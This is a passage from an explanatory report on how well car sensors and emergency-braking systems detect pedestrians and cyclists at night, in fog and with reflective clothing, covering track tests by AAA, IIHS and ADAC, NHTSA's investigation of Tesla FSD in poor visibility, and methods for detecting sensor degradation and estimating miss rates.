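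| Sensors | Pedestrians within 25 m | Pedestrians beyond 25 m | Cyclists within 25 m | Cyclists beyond 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 38% | 20% | 39% | 21% |
| Radar and thermal camera | 63% | 53% | 67% | 44% |
| Lidar | 87% | 76% | 90% | 73% |

The gains are large, but they rest on about 500 test frames. The whole labelled set has 4,724 objects in four classes, recorded in daylight, at night and in rain, with no fog or snow. Yan and Wang compared radar plus a thermal camera with radar plus a visible camera only on cars, so the results do not show that the thermal camera is the better choice for detecting people. For cars at night within 25 m, the two combinations performed about equally (85% against 84%), but in rain beyond 25 m, the one with the thermal camera scored 78% and the other 71%.

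Little data has been available to check these results against. Peng and colleagues' 2025 list of public 4D radar datasets that cover bad weather or poor light does not include ThermRad, and only two of the datasets it does include have a thermal camera. One is for estimating distances in smoke and the other is for mapping, and neither is designed for detecting people. Bijelic and colleagues recorded thermal images alongside radar in real fog and snow in 2019 but left the thermal images out of their detector, as Palladin and colleagues did six years later.

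## How do cars on sale perform in the dark, in fog and with reflective clothing?

Benchmarks score a detector on recorded images. In a track test, a complete car drives towards a dummy, and engineers check whether it stops in time. They cannot tell from a collision alone which stage failed, but the distances at which the car warned and braked narrow it down a little.

### Four sedans by day and at night

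*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, gives the result of every run. AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 on a dry track in California. Each car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph) while a 1.8 m adult dummy with moving legs crossed its path at walking speed. Without braking, the middle of the bumper would hit the dummy. At night the only light came from the low-beam headlights. The driver held a steady speed until the car gave a warning, then released the accelerator within half a second and never touched the brake.

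The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material (ANSI Class 3, which road workers and first responders wear). AAA ran each combination five times per car, for a total of 80 runs. The table shows how many runs in each set of five ended without a collision.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
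|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

When the dummy wore ordinary clothes at night, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs (60%). In 2019 AAA ran the same test four times on an earlier version of each of these four models, and none warned or braked in any of the 16 runs. The improvement is large, but it varies widely between cars, and AAA chose the models to match the 2019 test, so 60% is not an estimate for new cars in general.

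In five of the eight collisions, the car slowed to between 11 and 35 km/h before hitting the dummy. In the other three, two with the Accord and one with the Malibu, the car gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed.

### How late the warnings came

The next table gives the average distances from the dummy, in ordinary clothes, at which each car warned the driver and began to brake. The averages exclude runs without a response.

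| Car | Warning, day | Warning, night | Braking, day | Braking, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 18 m | 9 m | 11 m | 8 m |
| Toyota Camry | 22 m | 22 m | 12 m | 13 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 19 m | 11 m | 10 m | 8 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 25 m | 26 m | None | 3 m |

At 40 km/h, the Camry and the Model 3 warned at about the same distance in the dark as in daylight. Their software probably detected the dummy earlier but issued the warning only when a collision looked likely. The Accord and the Malibu warned about 8 m later at night, a delay of roughly three-quarters of a second.

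The dummy started walking when the car was about 40 m away, which is within the reach of most low beams in the IIHS headlight tests, so some light probably fell on its legs from the start. In the Accord and the Malibu, the image may have been too weak, or the detector may have needed more time to reach a confident detection. We can't tell which from AAA's measurements.

In two Malibu runs, the car began to brake just under 9 m from the dummy. In one, it stopped 1.2 m short, with a peak deceleration of 1.03 g (about 10 m/s²). In the other, it reached only 0.69 g and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. The car had responded to the dummy both times, so the failure came after it began to brake. The software may have lost the dummy again or commanded less braking, but AAA gives no cause.

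The Tesla results depend partly on the driver. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Model 3 warned every time but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only by regenerative braking, which reached no more than 0.2 g. This begins when the driver releases the accelerator and the electric motor starts to work as a generator. Two of the five runs ended in impacts at about 26 km/h. At 0.2 g a car needs about 31 m to stop from 40 km/h, and the warnings came when the car was 24 to 27 m from the dummy. In the three runs without a collision, the car was therefore still moving when it passed the dummy, which had walked clear by 14 to 22 cm. AAA calls regenerative braking sufficient in this condition, which overstates how well it worked.

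At night the Model 3 did brake, but only about 3 m from the dummy, after regenerative braking had slowed it to roughly 30 km/h. A car still travelling at 40 km/h needs at least 6 m to stop, even braking at 1 g. The system might brake earlier when a distracted driver ignores the warning and keeps accelerating, but AAA did not test that.

All of these distances are for cars travelling at 40 km/h. In its best run at night, the Accord began to brake 9.9 m from the dummy. If it began to brake at the same distance at 60 km/h, it would hit the dummy at about 33 km/h, even with immediate braking at 1 g.

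### Reflective strips and a car that doesn't slow

High-visibility clothing made no difference by day for the Accord, Camry and Malibu. At night it seemed to help the Malibu, but the Accord stopped responding and hit the dummy at about 40 km/h in all five runs, without giving a warning.

However, five runs with each type of clothing is a small sample. The Accord responded in three of the ten night runs, all with ordinary clothes. If clothing made no difference, that split would still occur by chance about one time in twelve, and a gain at least as large as the Malibu's about one time in four. AAA's figures alone are therefore only moderate evidence that reflective clothing affects either car.

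An earlier IIHS study supports the Honda result. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs, again at 40 km/h with an adult dummy crossing the road. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips in a "biological motion" arrangement. These strips mark the moving parts of the body, because people readily recognise a walker from a few points that move with the limbs. Light towers lit the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The federal recommendation is 20 lux, according to Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*.

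The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Forester's 2% was a single run, which implies about 50 runs per car. The table shows how much speed each car lost before reaching the dummy.

| Condition | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothes, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black clothes, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
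| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

CarSifu's *Car safety tech has 'blind spot' for high-vis jackets, study suggests* reports that the CR-V also failed to slow for the reflective jacket, and that the Forester failed only once, with the reflective strips in very low light. Two Honda models from different years therefore failed in the same way in tests by separate teams. The two Hondas may share software, so this is better evidence about Honda's system than about emergency braking in general.

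Street lighting helped less reliably than high beams. The CX-5 braked harder for a dummy in black as the light increased, and the CR-V slowed somewhat at 10 and 20 lux when the dummy wore black or white. Neither car slowed at any light level when the dummy wore reflective strips.

Earlier versions of these cars earned good ratings, which did not reveal the gap. In IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019), the 2018–19 CR-V and the 2019 Forester both earned the top grade, "superior", and the 2018–19 CX-5 earned the next one, "advanced". Those ratings were for other model years and test conditions, but a buyer could reasonably have expected the CR-V and the Forester to perform alike.

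Subaru's system relies on two visible-light cameras and measures distance by comparing their images. Its results show that visible-light cameras can be enough to stop a car for a pedestrian on a dark, dry road at 40 km/h. The Model 3 probably relies on cameras alone as well, given Tesla's move away from radar. AAA does not list the sensors in each of its test cars and says only that such systems often use cameras and radar.

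### Children with reflective clothing

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC (2026) published a night test of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary warning vest. When the dummy wore standardised reflective work clothing instead, almost all the cars reacted too late or not at all.

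The results for children followed the same pattern. All six cars detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all of them failed to detect one with reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the CLA detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran into the road from behind a parked car. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026) also reports that only the CLA stopped in time for the child dummy in this clothing.

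ADAC based the runs on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, but set a separate reference speed for each car. Outfits can be compared fairly within each car, since its speed stayed the same, but the results do not rank the six cars against each other. The CLA's success therefore does not prove that it would beat the Tucson at the same speed.

In the children's test, the school bag added reflectors but also changed the outline of the child's back and shoulders, and either change could have made a detector fail. The adult test, where this problem was smaller, produced a similar failure, so the reflective material is the likelier cause.

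ADAC's test was small, but it found the problem in other makes. In the American tests, the cars that stopped responding altogether were two Hondas and a Mazda. ADAC tested neither brand, yet nearly every car it tested had trouble. Euro NCAP does not yet require cars to detect people in this kind of clothing, so a carmaker could do well in the standard night tests without finding the fault.

### Why might a reflector hide a person?

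Ordinary cloth scatters light in all directions, so only a little of it returns to the car. Retroreflective material sends most of the light back towards its source. To a driver or camera close to the headlights, a retroreflective strip on a sleeve can appear hundreds of times brighter than the dark cloth beside it. If a car brakes for a person in a black coat but not for one in a coat with reflective strips, the reason cannot be that too little light came back from the person.

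Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate, or that the detection algorithms may fail when pedestrians look different at night. ADAC suspects that the software that classifies road users is more to blame than the sensors, and thinks updates could fix many of the problems. None of the three organisations tested its explanation. Doing so would require recordings from inside the cars.

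The hardware explanation would be the camera's limited dynamic range. Suppose a reflective strip is 500 times as bright as the coat it is on. If the camera sets its exposure so that the strip just reaches 255, the maximum value in an 8-bit image, the coat gets a value of about 0.5 and looks black. A longer exposure makes the coat visible, but the strips saturate and spread a glow over the cloth around them. Either way, the detector may receive a few bright bars without a body. Cameras that combine several exposures should reduce this problem.

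The software explanation is that the person is still visible in the image, but the detector does not recognise the pattern of bright bars and dark gaps as a person. This would be a form of domain shift, because people in full reflective clothing are probably rare in training images. The detector may also have learned to associate bright strips at night with road signs, barriers and marker posts, and to ignore them. Swinging strips should be easy to tell from a marker post in a video, but a detector that processes one frame at a time cannot detect this motion.

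The Accord avoided the dummy in all five daytime runs with the same fluorescent outfit that it did not respond to at night. Its detector can therefore recognise a person dressed like that, and the failure at night must involve headlights, darkness or both. The placement of the strips may also matter. ADAC's cars coped with a vest, which covers only the upper body, while the CX-5 did not slow for strips placed to show the limbs moving. But the Camry and the Model 3 avoided a dummy in a reflective shirt and trousers every time at night, so no arrangement of strips makes every system fail.

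Radar should help here, since a thin reflective strip on a sleeve hardly changes the echo from a body. If a car with a forward radar still drives into the dummy at full speed, its software presumably needs the camera to confirm that the echo is a person. That would fit the previous section, where radar alone found few pedestrians.

Engineers could separate some of these explanations on a test track by covering the reflective strips with matt tape and leaving the rest of the outfit unchanged. If the car then braked, the reflection, rather than the fluorescent cloth, would explain its earlier failure. To tell whether the image was overexposed or the detector failed to recognise the pedestrian in a usable image, they would need the camera's raw frames and the detector's scores, which normally only the carmaker and its suppliers have.

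Pedestrians should keep wearing reflective clothing, as Hesse also stresses, because it makes them much easier for human drivers to see, and the driver is still responsible for braking in all of these cars. The people most exposed to the fault are those whose jobs require the clothing, such as road workers and paramedics at the roadside.

### What crash records add

Track tests show what a car does in one arranged situation, while crash records cover real roads and drivers but take years to build up. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 study by Cicchino that found emergency braking with pedestrian detection lowered the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people in reflective garb* (2025) reports an overall reduction of 27%. It also quotes Kidd, who calls the technology "amazing" but says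 it is still in its early stages and will not respond to everything.

Only 20% of US pedestrian deaths occur in daylight, so a system that worked only in daylight and prevented half of those deaths would reduce the total by just 10%.

The crash data and the track results are more consistent than they first appear. The 2022 study could only include cars already on the road by then, and the 2019 models in AAA's test did not respond to a pedestrian at night in any run, so one would expect such cars to show no effect in the dark. The 2022 result therefore does not rule out that newer systems prevent crashes at night, and AAA's later results give some reason to expect that they do.

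The benefit will probably still be smaller than the rise from 0% to 60% suggests. AAA's dummy walked at a steady pace across an empty, dry road, and the car approached at 40 km/h. Many fatal crashes happen on faster roads, where the car has to detect the person much further ahead. There may also be oncoming headlights, parked cars or rain on the windscreen. However, the test could also understate the benefit, because the AAA driver did not brake. Real drivers often do, and a warning 22 m ahead may be enough to prompt an alert driver to brake.

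### Fog and cyclists

AAA and IIHS varied the light and the clothing but not the weather, so their results cannot simply be applied to fog, which would make the same test harder. On a clear night, the Camry gave its warning 22 m from the person. By the fog formula given earlier, with 50 m visibility the camera would receive only about 7% as much direct headlight return from that distance as in clear air. At 9 m, where the Accord warned, it would receive about a third as much.

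A system that depends on a visible-light camera would therefore probably warn later in fog, even if it works well on a clear night. The Camry might have some margin, because it seems to detect the dummy before it needs to act. The Accord and the Malibu had almost no margin even in clear air. Radar would lose hardly any of its signal in fog, but it would not make the car brake sooner if the software waits for the camera to confirm a pedestrian.

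The three organisations used pedestrian dummies in these tests, so the results may not apply to cyclists. A cyclist crosses the road faster, so the car has to detect them further to the side. Two seconds before a collision at 40 km/h, the car is 22 m from the point of impact. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is then 2.8 m to one side, about 7° from straight ahead. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h is 8.3 m to the side, or about 21°, where low beams usually give much less light.

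Reflective material may also be a problem with cyclists. Bicycles have reflectors on their pedals and wheels, and many riders wear reflective vests or ankle bands at night. These move much like the strips that the CR-V and the CX-5 did not slow for. A bicycle lamp adds another bright spot near the rider's body. It could help a detector that has learned to associate such lights with cyclists, or hide the rider in glare if it shines straight into the camera.

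## Can a vehicle tell when it cannot see well enough?

In three of AAA's night runs, the car drove into the dummy at full speed without any warning. The software presumably had no pedestrian on its list of detected objects, or none that it trusted. An empty list looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector could not have found anyone.

How much an empty list is worth depends on the detector's miss rate m at that moment. If p is the chance that a person is ahead, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone is there even though the list is empty (ignoring false positives):

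P = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a pedestrian or cyclist is ahead. If the detector has a miss rate of 5%, an empty detection list lowers that chance to 0.1%. If dense fog raises the miss rate to 90%, an empty list lowers the chance only to 1.8%, so it provides almost no evidence that the road is clear. A car therefore needs degradation detection, a check on whether its sensors can still see well enough.

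### Checking the picture

The simplest checks use the image alone. Dirt, fog and glare all reduce the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the software can look for them by measuring those differences in each patch of the image. A patch that never changes while the car is moving probably shows dirt on the lens, and if the whole image stays the same, the camera has frozen. Many pixels at the maximum value suggest glare.

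These checks need little computation but can easily give the wrong result. An unlit country road looks dark and featureless even through a clean lens, while sensor noise makes neighbouring pixels differ even when the picture shows nothing useful. Developers can also train a small network on labelled images from dirty, fogged and dazzled cameras, but it may not recognise types of obstruction missing from its training data.

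A car also needs to know how far it can see. Lane markings offer one way to measure this in fog, because the dashes of a line all have about the same brightness. By the fog formula given earlier, the difference in brightness between a dash and the road shrinks with distance. If the differences are D₁ at distance d₁ and D₂ at distance d₂, the extinction coefficient is

β = ln(D₁/D₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the difference is 80 brightness levels at 10 m and 30 at 30 m, β is 0.049 per metre and the visibility is about 61 m. The method is less reliable at night because headlights light the near dashes more strongly than the far ones. Road markings also reflect headlights much better than a dark coat does, so a car may detect a line from much farther away than it would detect a pedestrian. Snow may cover the markings, leaving none to measure.

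### Comparing sensors and detectors

If the radar tracks a car 40 m ahead and the camera's detector finds nothing there, one of them is wrong. A single conflict may be only a false radar echo. Suppose, though, that in good visibility the detector confirms 95% of the vehicles that the radar tracks within 60 m. It would then miss three different vehicles in a row only about once in 8,000 times, so three misses are strong evidence that something is impairing the camera.

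This comparison works best in traffic. On an empty road there may be nothing to compare, although a car with a detailed map can check whether it still detects the mapped signs and lamp posts. Pedestrians are poor test objects because radar alone detects few of them.

Comparing two visible cameras is a weaker check than comparing a camera with a radar, because the same condition can make both cameras fail at once, which is called common-cause failure. A low sun dazzles every camera that faces it, and dense fog degrades both visible and thermal images. Both detectors then report nothing, and because their outputs agree, comparing them does not reveal the failure.

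Engineers can also train several detectors separately, from different random starting values, and run them on the same image as an ensemble. If three detectors score a box at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, the result is fairly secure. If they score it at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the image is probably unlike the ones they were trained on. But ensembles have the same weakness, because if all three detectors miss the person, there are no scores to compare. Running three detectors also takes about three times the computation of running one.

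### How far to trust a confidence score

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the boxes it gives a score of 0.8 should contain a person. Researchers measure this by grouping the boxes by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct. The table shows invented results for a detector that outputs 100 boxes in fog.

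| Average score | Boxes | Correct boxes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 (40%) | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 0.1 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each group:

E = Σ (n_b/N)·|share correct − average score|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in a group and N is the total number of boxes. The result is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.13. On average, this detector's scores are 13 percentage points too high.

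A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before turning it into a score:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75. Engineers choose T using labelled images, so a value chosen on clear days may be wrong in fog, where detections with the same score can have a different chance of being correct. Scaling also leaves the order of the boxes unchanged, so a faint person who scores below a patch of background will still score below it.

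Calibration has a more basic limit as a warning sign, because it covers only the boxes the detector outputs. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues described earlier, YOLO11m found about a third fewer people at night than by day, but its precision hardly changed. Precision at one threshold is only a partial check on calibration, but it suggests that the boxes were about as trustworthy in the dark as in daylight. A car that monitored only the quality of its detections could have failed to register that it was missing more people.

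### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla shows what can happen on the road when a system fails to detect that its vision has degraded. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises. It relies only on cameras.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reports that a 2021 Model Y killed the pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

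On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical stage. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

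Only one of the nine crashes is known to have killed a pedestrian, so the case provides little direct evidence about pedestrians or cyclists. But a car is much larger than a person, so a system that fails to detect a car in glare will probably miss a person too.

The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

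The agency has also narrowed its description of the possible defect. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. The agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

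The investigation largely excludes ordinary darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and gives darkness and general rain as examples of conditions that headlights and wipers may clear. The track tests in the previous section give reason to doubt that headlights are enough, since several cars with their low beams on failed to stop for a pedestrian on a dry road.

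NHTSA also requests data on two classifiers, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training images that show fog, glare or dust. Because poor visibility is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose cameras are impaired in 1% of all minutes driven, and a monitor catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong and drivers may learn to ignore them.

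Annoyance of this kind could explain why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. That is only a guess, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on safety. Drivers can easily miss a silent yellow message while watching the road, and are even more likely to miss it if they are distracted.

### Tesla's replies

Krisher reported that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must always be ready to intervene. The company did not immediately comment on the March 2026 upgrade, according to Newsday.

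Tesla's technical response was an update to its degradation detection system. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing the update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the analysis implies that the other six would have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

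Tesla also claims to have eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described "direct photon-counting" as the breakthrough, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the system bypasses the image signal processor, which normally turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture. This could help because processing can remove small differences in brightness. If a sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and the processed image has only 256, each step in the image covers 16 raw levels. A person 10 raw levels darker than the glow around them could then disappear in the processed image but remain in the raw data.

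But raw readings can't recover a person from a saturated part of the image, or restore contrast that fog and dust removed before the light reached the camera. The claim is therefore plausible for moderate glare, much too strong for a low sun shining straight into the lens, and irrelevant to fog.

Outsiders cannot check Tesla's account of photon counting. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on it in July 2025 and asked the agency to keep the marked material secret, arguing in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that disclosure would help competitors. Tesla had already asked for its first answers to stay confidential "in perpetuity" in an earlier *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), which also argued that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand.

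Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and false alarms. By early December 2026 the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one would normally end by September 2027.

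### Would radar have helped?

Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed its degradation detection system as part of that change. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Musk conceded in private messages, quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar made the combined signal worse.

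This argument has some merit for pedestrians, because radar alone detects very few of them and false echoes can make a car brake unnecessarily. But radar detects vehicles well in fog, and in all the further crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle or never detected it. A radar echo from a car that the cameras missed would also have been a sign that the cameras were failing, even if the software never braked for the echo itself. Radar is therefore easier to justify as a check on the cameras than as a way to detect pedestrians.

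One of the papers Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to the changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of what cameras cannot do, and has asked for the emails and test records behind it. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this subject, expects the paper to show that the company knew radar would help. The paper's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

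### Slow down, hand over or stop

A car that detects its cameras are failing can first try to clean them. Tesla's release notes for December 2024 mention better camera cleaning, according to NHTSA. Cleaning does not remove fog, glare or condensation behind the camera's cover. Electrek describes this condensation as a known problem in Teslas.

Slowing down helps in almost any kind of poor visibility. If the detector reliably finds people up to a distance D, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is

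v = a·(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

where t is the delay before braking and a the deceleration. In the example with 61 m visibility, suppose the detector is reliable only up to 30 m. With a half-second delay, the limit is about 62 km/h on a dry road and 43 km/h on a slippery one. On a motorway, though, a car that slows to 43 km/h in fog may be hit from behind. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, is supposed to control its speed more naturally in bad weather, as 纯电星球News (2026), in *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*, reports. That does not indicate whether the car chooses its speed by how far it can see.

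The car can also warn the driver and hand over control, or it can stop. Stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so nothing links these crashes to poor visibility, but they show why a car should try to pull off the road before it stops. The safest choice is often not to set off, or not to let the driver switch the system on. That requires a forecast or a reliable check at the start, and doesn't help with a fog bank halfway through the trip.

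### What is a late warning worth?

A driver needs time to notice a warning, look for the danger and start to brake. The car covers a distance v·T in the T seconds between the warning and the collision. To stop in time, that distance has to be at least v·t_r + v²/(2a), where t_r is the driver's reaction time. Dividing by v gives the shortest useful warning:

T = t_r + v/(2a)

American road designers usually allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react. At 100 km/h, the warning then has to come 4.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle on a dry road, and 7.1 seconds before on a slippery one. The table shows the speed at which a car travelling at 100 km/h would hit a stationary obstacle on a dry road if the driver brakes but the car does not brake automatically.

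| Warning before the collision | Driver reacts in 1.5 s | Driver reacts in 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 2 s | 86 km/h | 100 km/h |
| 3 s | 49 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 4 s | Stops | 49 km/h |
| 5 s | Stops | Stops |

A warning one second before impact gives no benefit in either column, though some drivers might still swerve. A driver looking at a phone will often need longer than 2.5 seconds to react. NHTSA has not published how many seconds "immediately before" meant in the Tesla crashes, but at motorway speed even two seconds would have been too few for most drivers.

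These times also hold only if the driver can see the obstacle after looking up. An alert about camera visibility does not identify a particular danger, and the driver has to look through the same fog or into the same sun. But the car could give this alert as soon as the fog begins to thicken, often long before anyone is in its path, so a late one is harder to excuse than a late collision warning.

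### With and without a driver

In a supervised car, the driver is supposed to catch what the sensors miss. That works only if drivers know when the system is performing poorly, and NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known. Tesla's advertising makes it harder for drivers to recognize the system's limits. The company wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that mentioned trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Promotional videos show drivers dancing, making espresso and moving the seat back until they can't reach the steering wheel. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each of 15 such examples implies that the system is more capable than it is.

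These posts are the closest Tesla has come to stating a weather limit for FSD there, and they amount to no limit. A driverless service can't reasonably take the same position, because it has no driver to fall back on. Its developer has to decide in advance which weather the cars may drive in, keep them parked when the forecast is worse, and give them a way to cope if conditions change during a trip. Krisher notes that nearly all other developers of automated vehicles use radar and lidar as well as cameras. This gives their cars more ways to check one sensor against another.

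Tesla's driverless Cybercab has no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). If glare blinds its cameras, a passenger cannot take over. The car has to detect the problem itself, slow down to match what it can still see, and find a safe place to stop using the same impaired cameras.

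## How could detection be shown to be reliable enough?

The developer of a driverless car needs to know before deployment how often the car will fail to detect a person in time. Benchmark scores don't measure this, because they are calculated from single images. Safety on the road depends on the whole encounter, in which a vehicle approaches a person over many camera frames.

### From frames to encounters

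Suppose a detector misses a person in 20% of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to find them before it must brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If the cause of a miss lasts for the whole approach, the chance stays at 20%. Real traffic is a mixture, and in a mixture the lasting causes dominate. If 1% of people stay undetectable throughout and all other misses are independent, about 1% of encounters fail, roughly 100,000 times the independent figure.

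Many causes of missed detections persist from frame to frame. A dark coat stays dark, a raindrop stays on the lens, and a person half hidden by a parked car may stay half hidden until the approaching vehicle is close. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how this affects detection delay for 666 objects in video, mostly vehicles and animals. If a detector finds an object with the same independent probability p in every frame, the average delay is 1/p − 1 frames, and the share of objects still undetected after W frames is (1 − p)^W. The table compares these predictions with the measured results.

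| Detector | Average delay | Undetected after 100 frames, predicted | Undetected after 100 frames, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18 frames | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| R-FCN | 34 frames | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| R-FCN, full processing of one frame in ten | 43 frames | 10.2% | 14.3% |

Faster R-CNN left nine times as many objects undetected as would be predicted if its misses were independent. The true gap is probably wider, because the prediction was based on an average delay that the hard objects had also lengthened. These objects were mostly tiny, blurred or largely hidden, as distant pedestrians at night often are.

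Such delays barely change average precision. When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object, mean average precision fell only from 64% to 63%, but their measure of delay rose from 9 to 14 frames. At 30 frames a second, a car at 60 km/h travels almost 3 m in five frames. In simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle had fewer collisions as the share of frames with a detection rose, but only up to about 75%. The longest gap without a detection affected collisions much more.

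Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out how many misses it takes to cause a crash. In their example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and checks for it ten times a second with a lidar detector. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more frames without braking make a collision unavoidable. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times in an approach of up to 55 frames. With independent misses at a rate p, the chance of that is

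P = Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(55−k)

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. In ordinary scenes the measured miss rate was 5.2%. Salay and colleagues used 6.7% to allow for sampling error, which gives about 1 in 87,000. In crowded scenes the detector missed slightly less, 4.5%, but they had only 67 frames to test, so they had to assume 11%. That gives about 1 in 490. Crowded scenes made up about 4% of the total, yet they accounted for almost 90% of the combined estimate of 1 in 10,000, simply because there was so little data on them.

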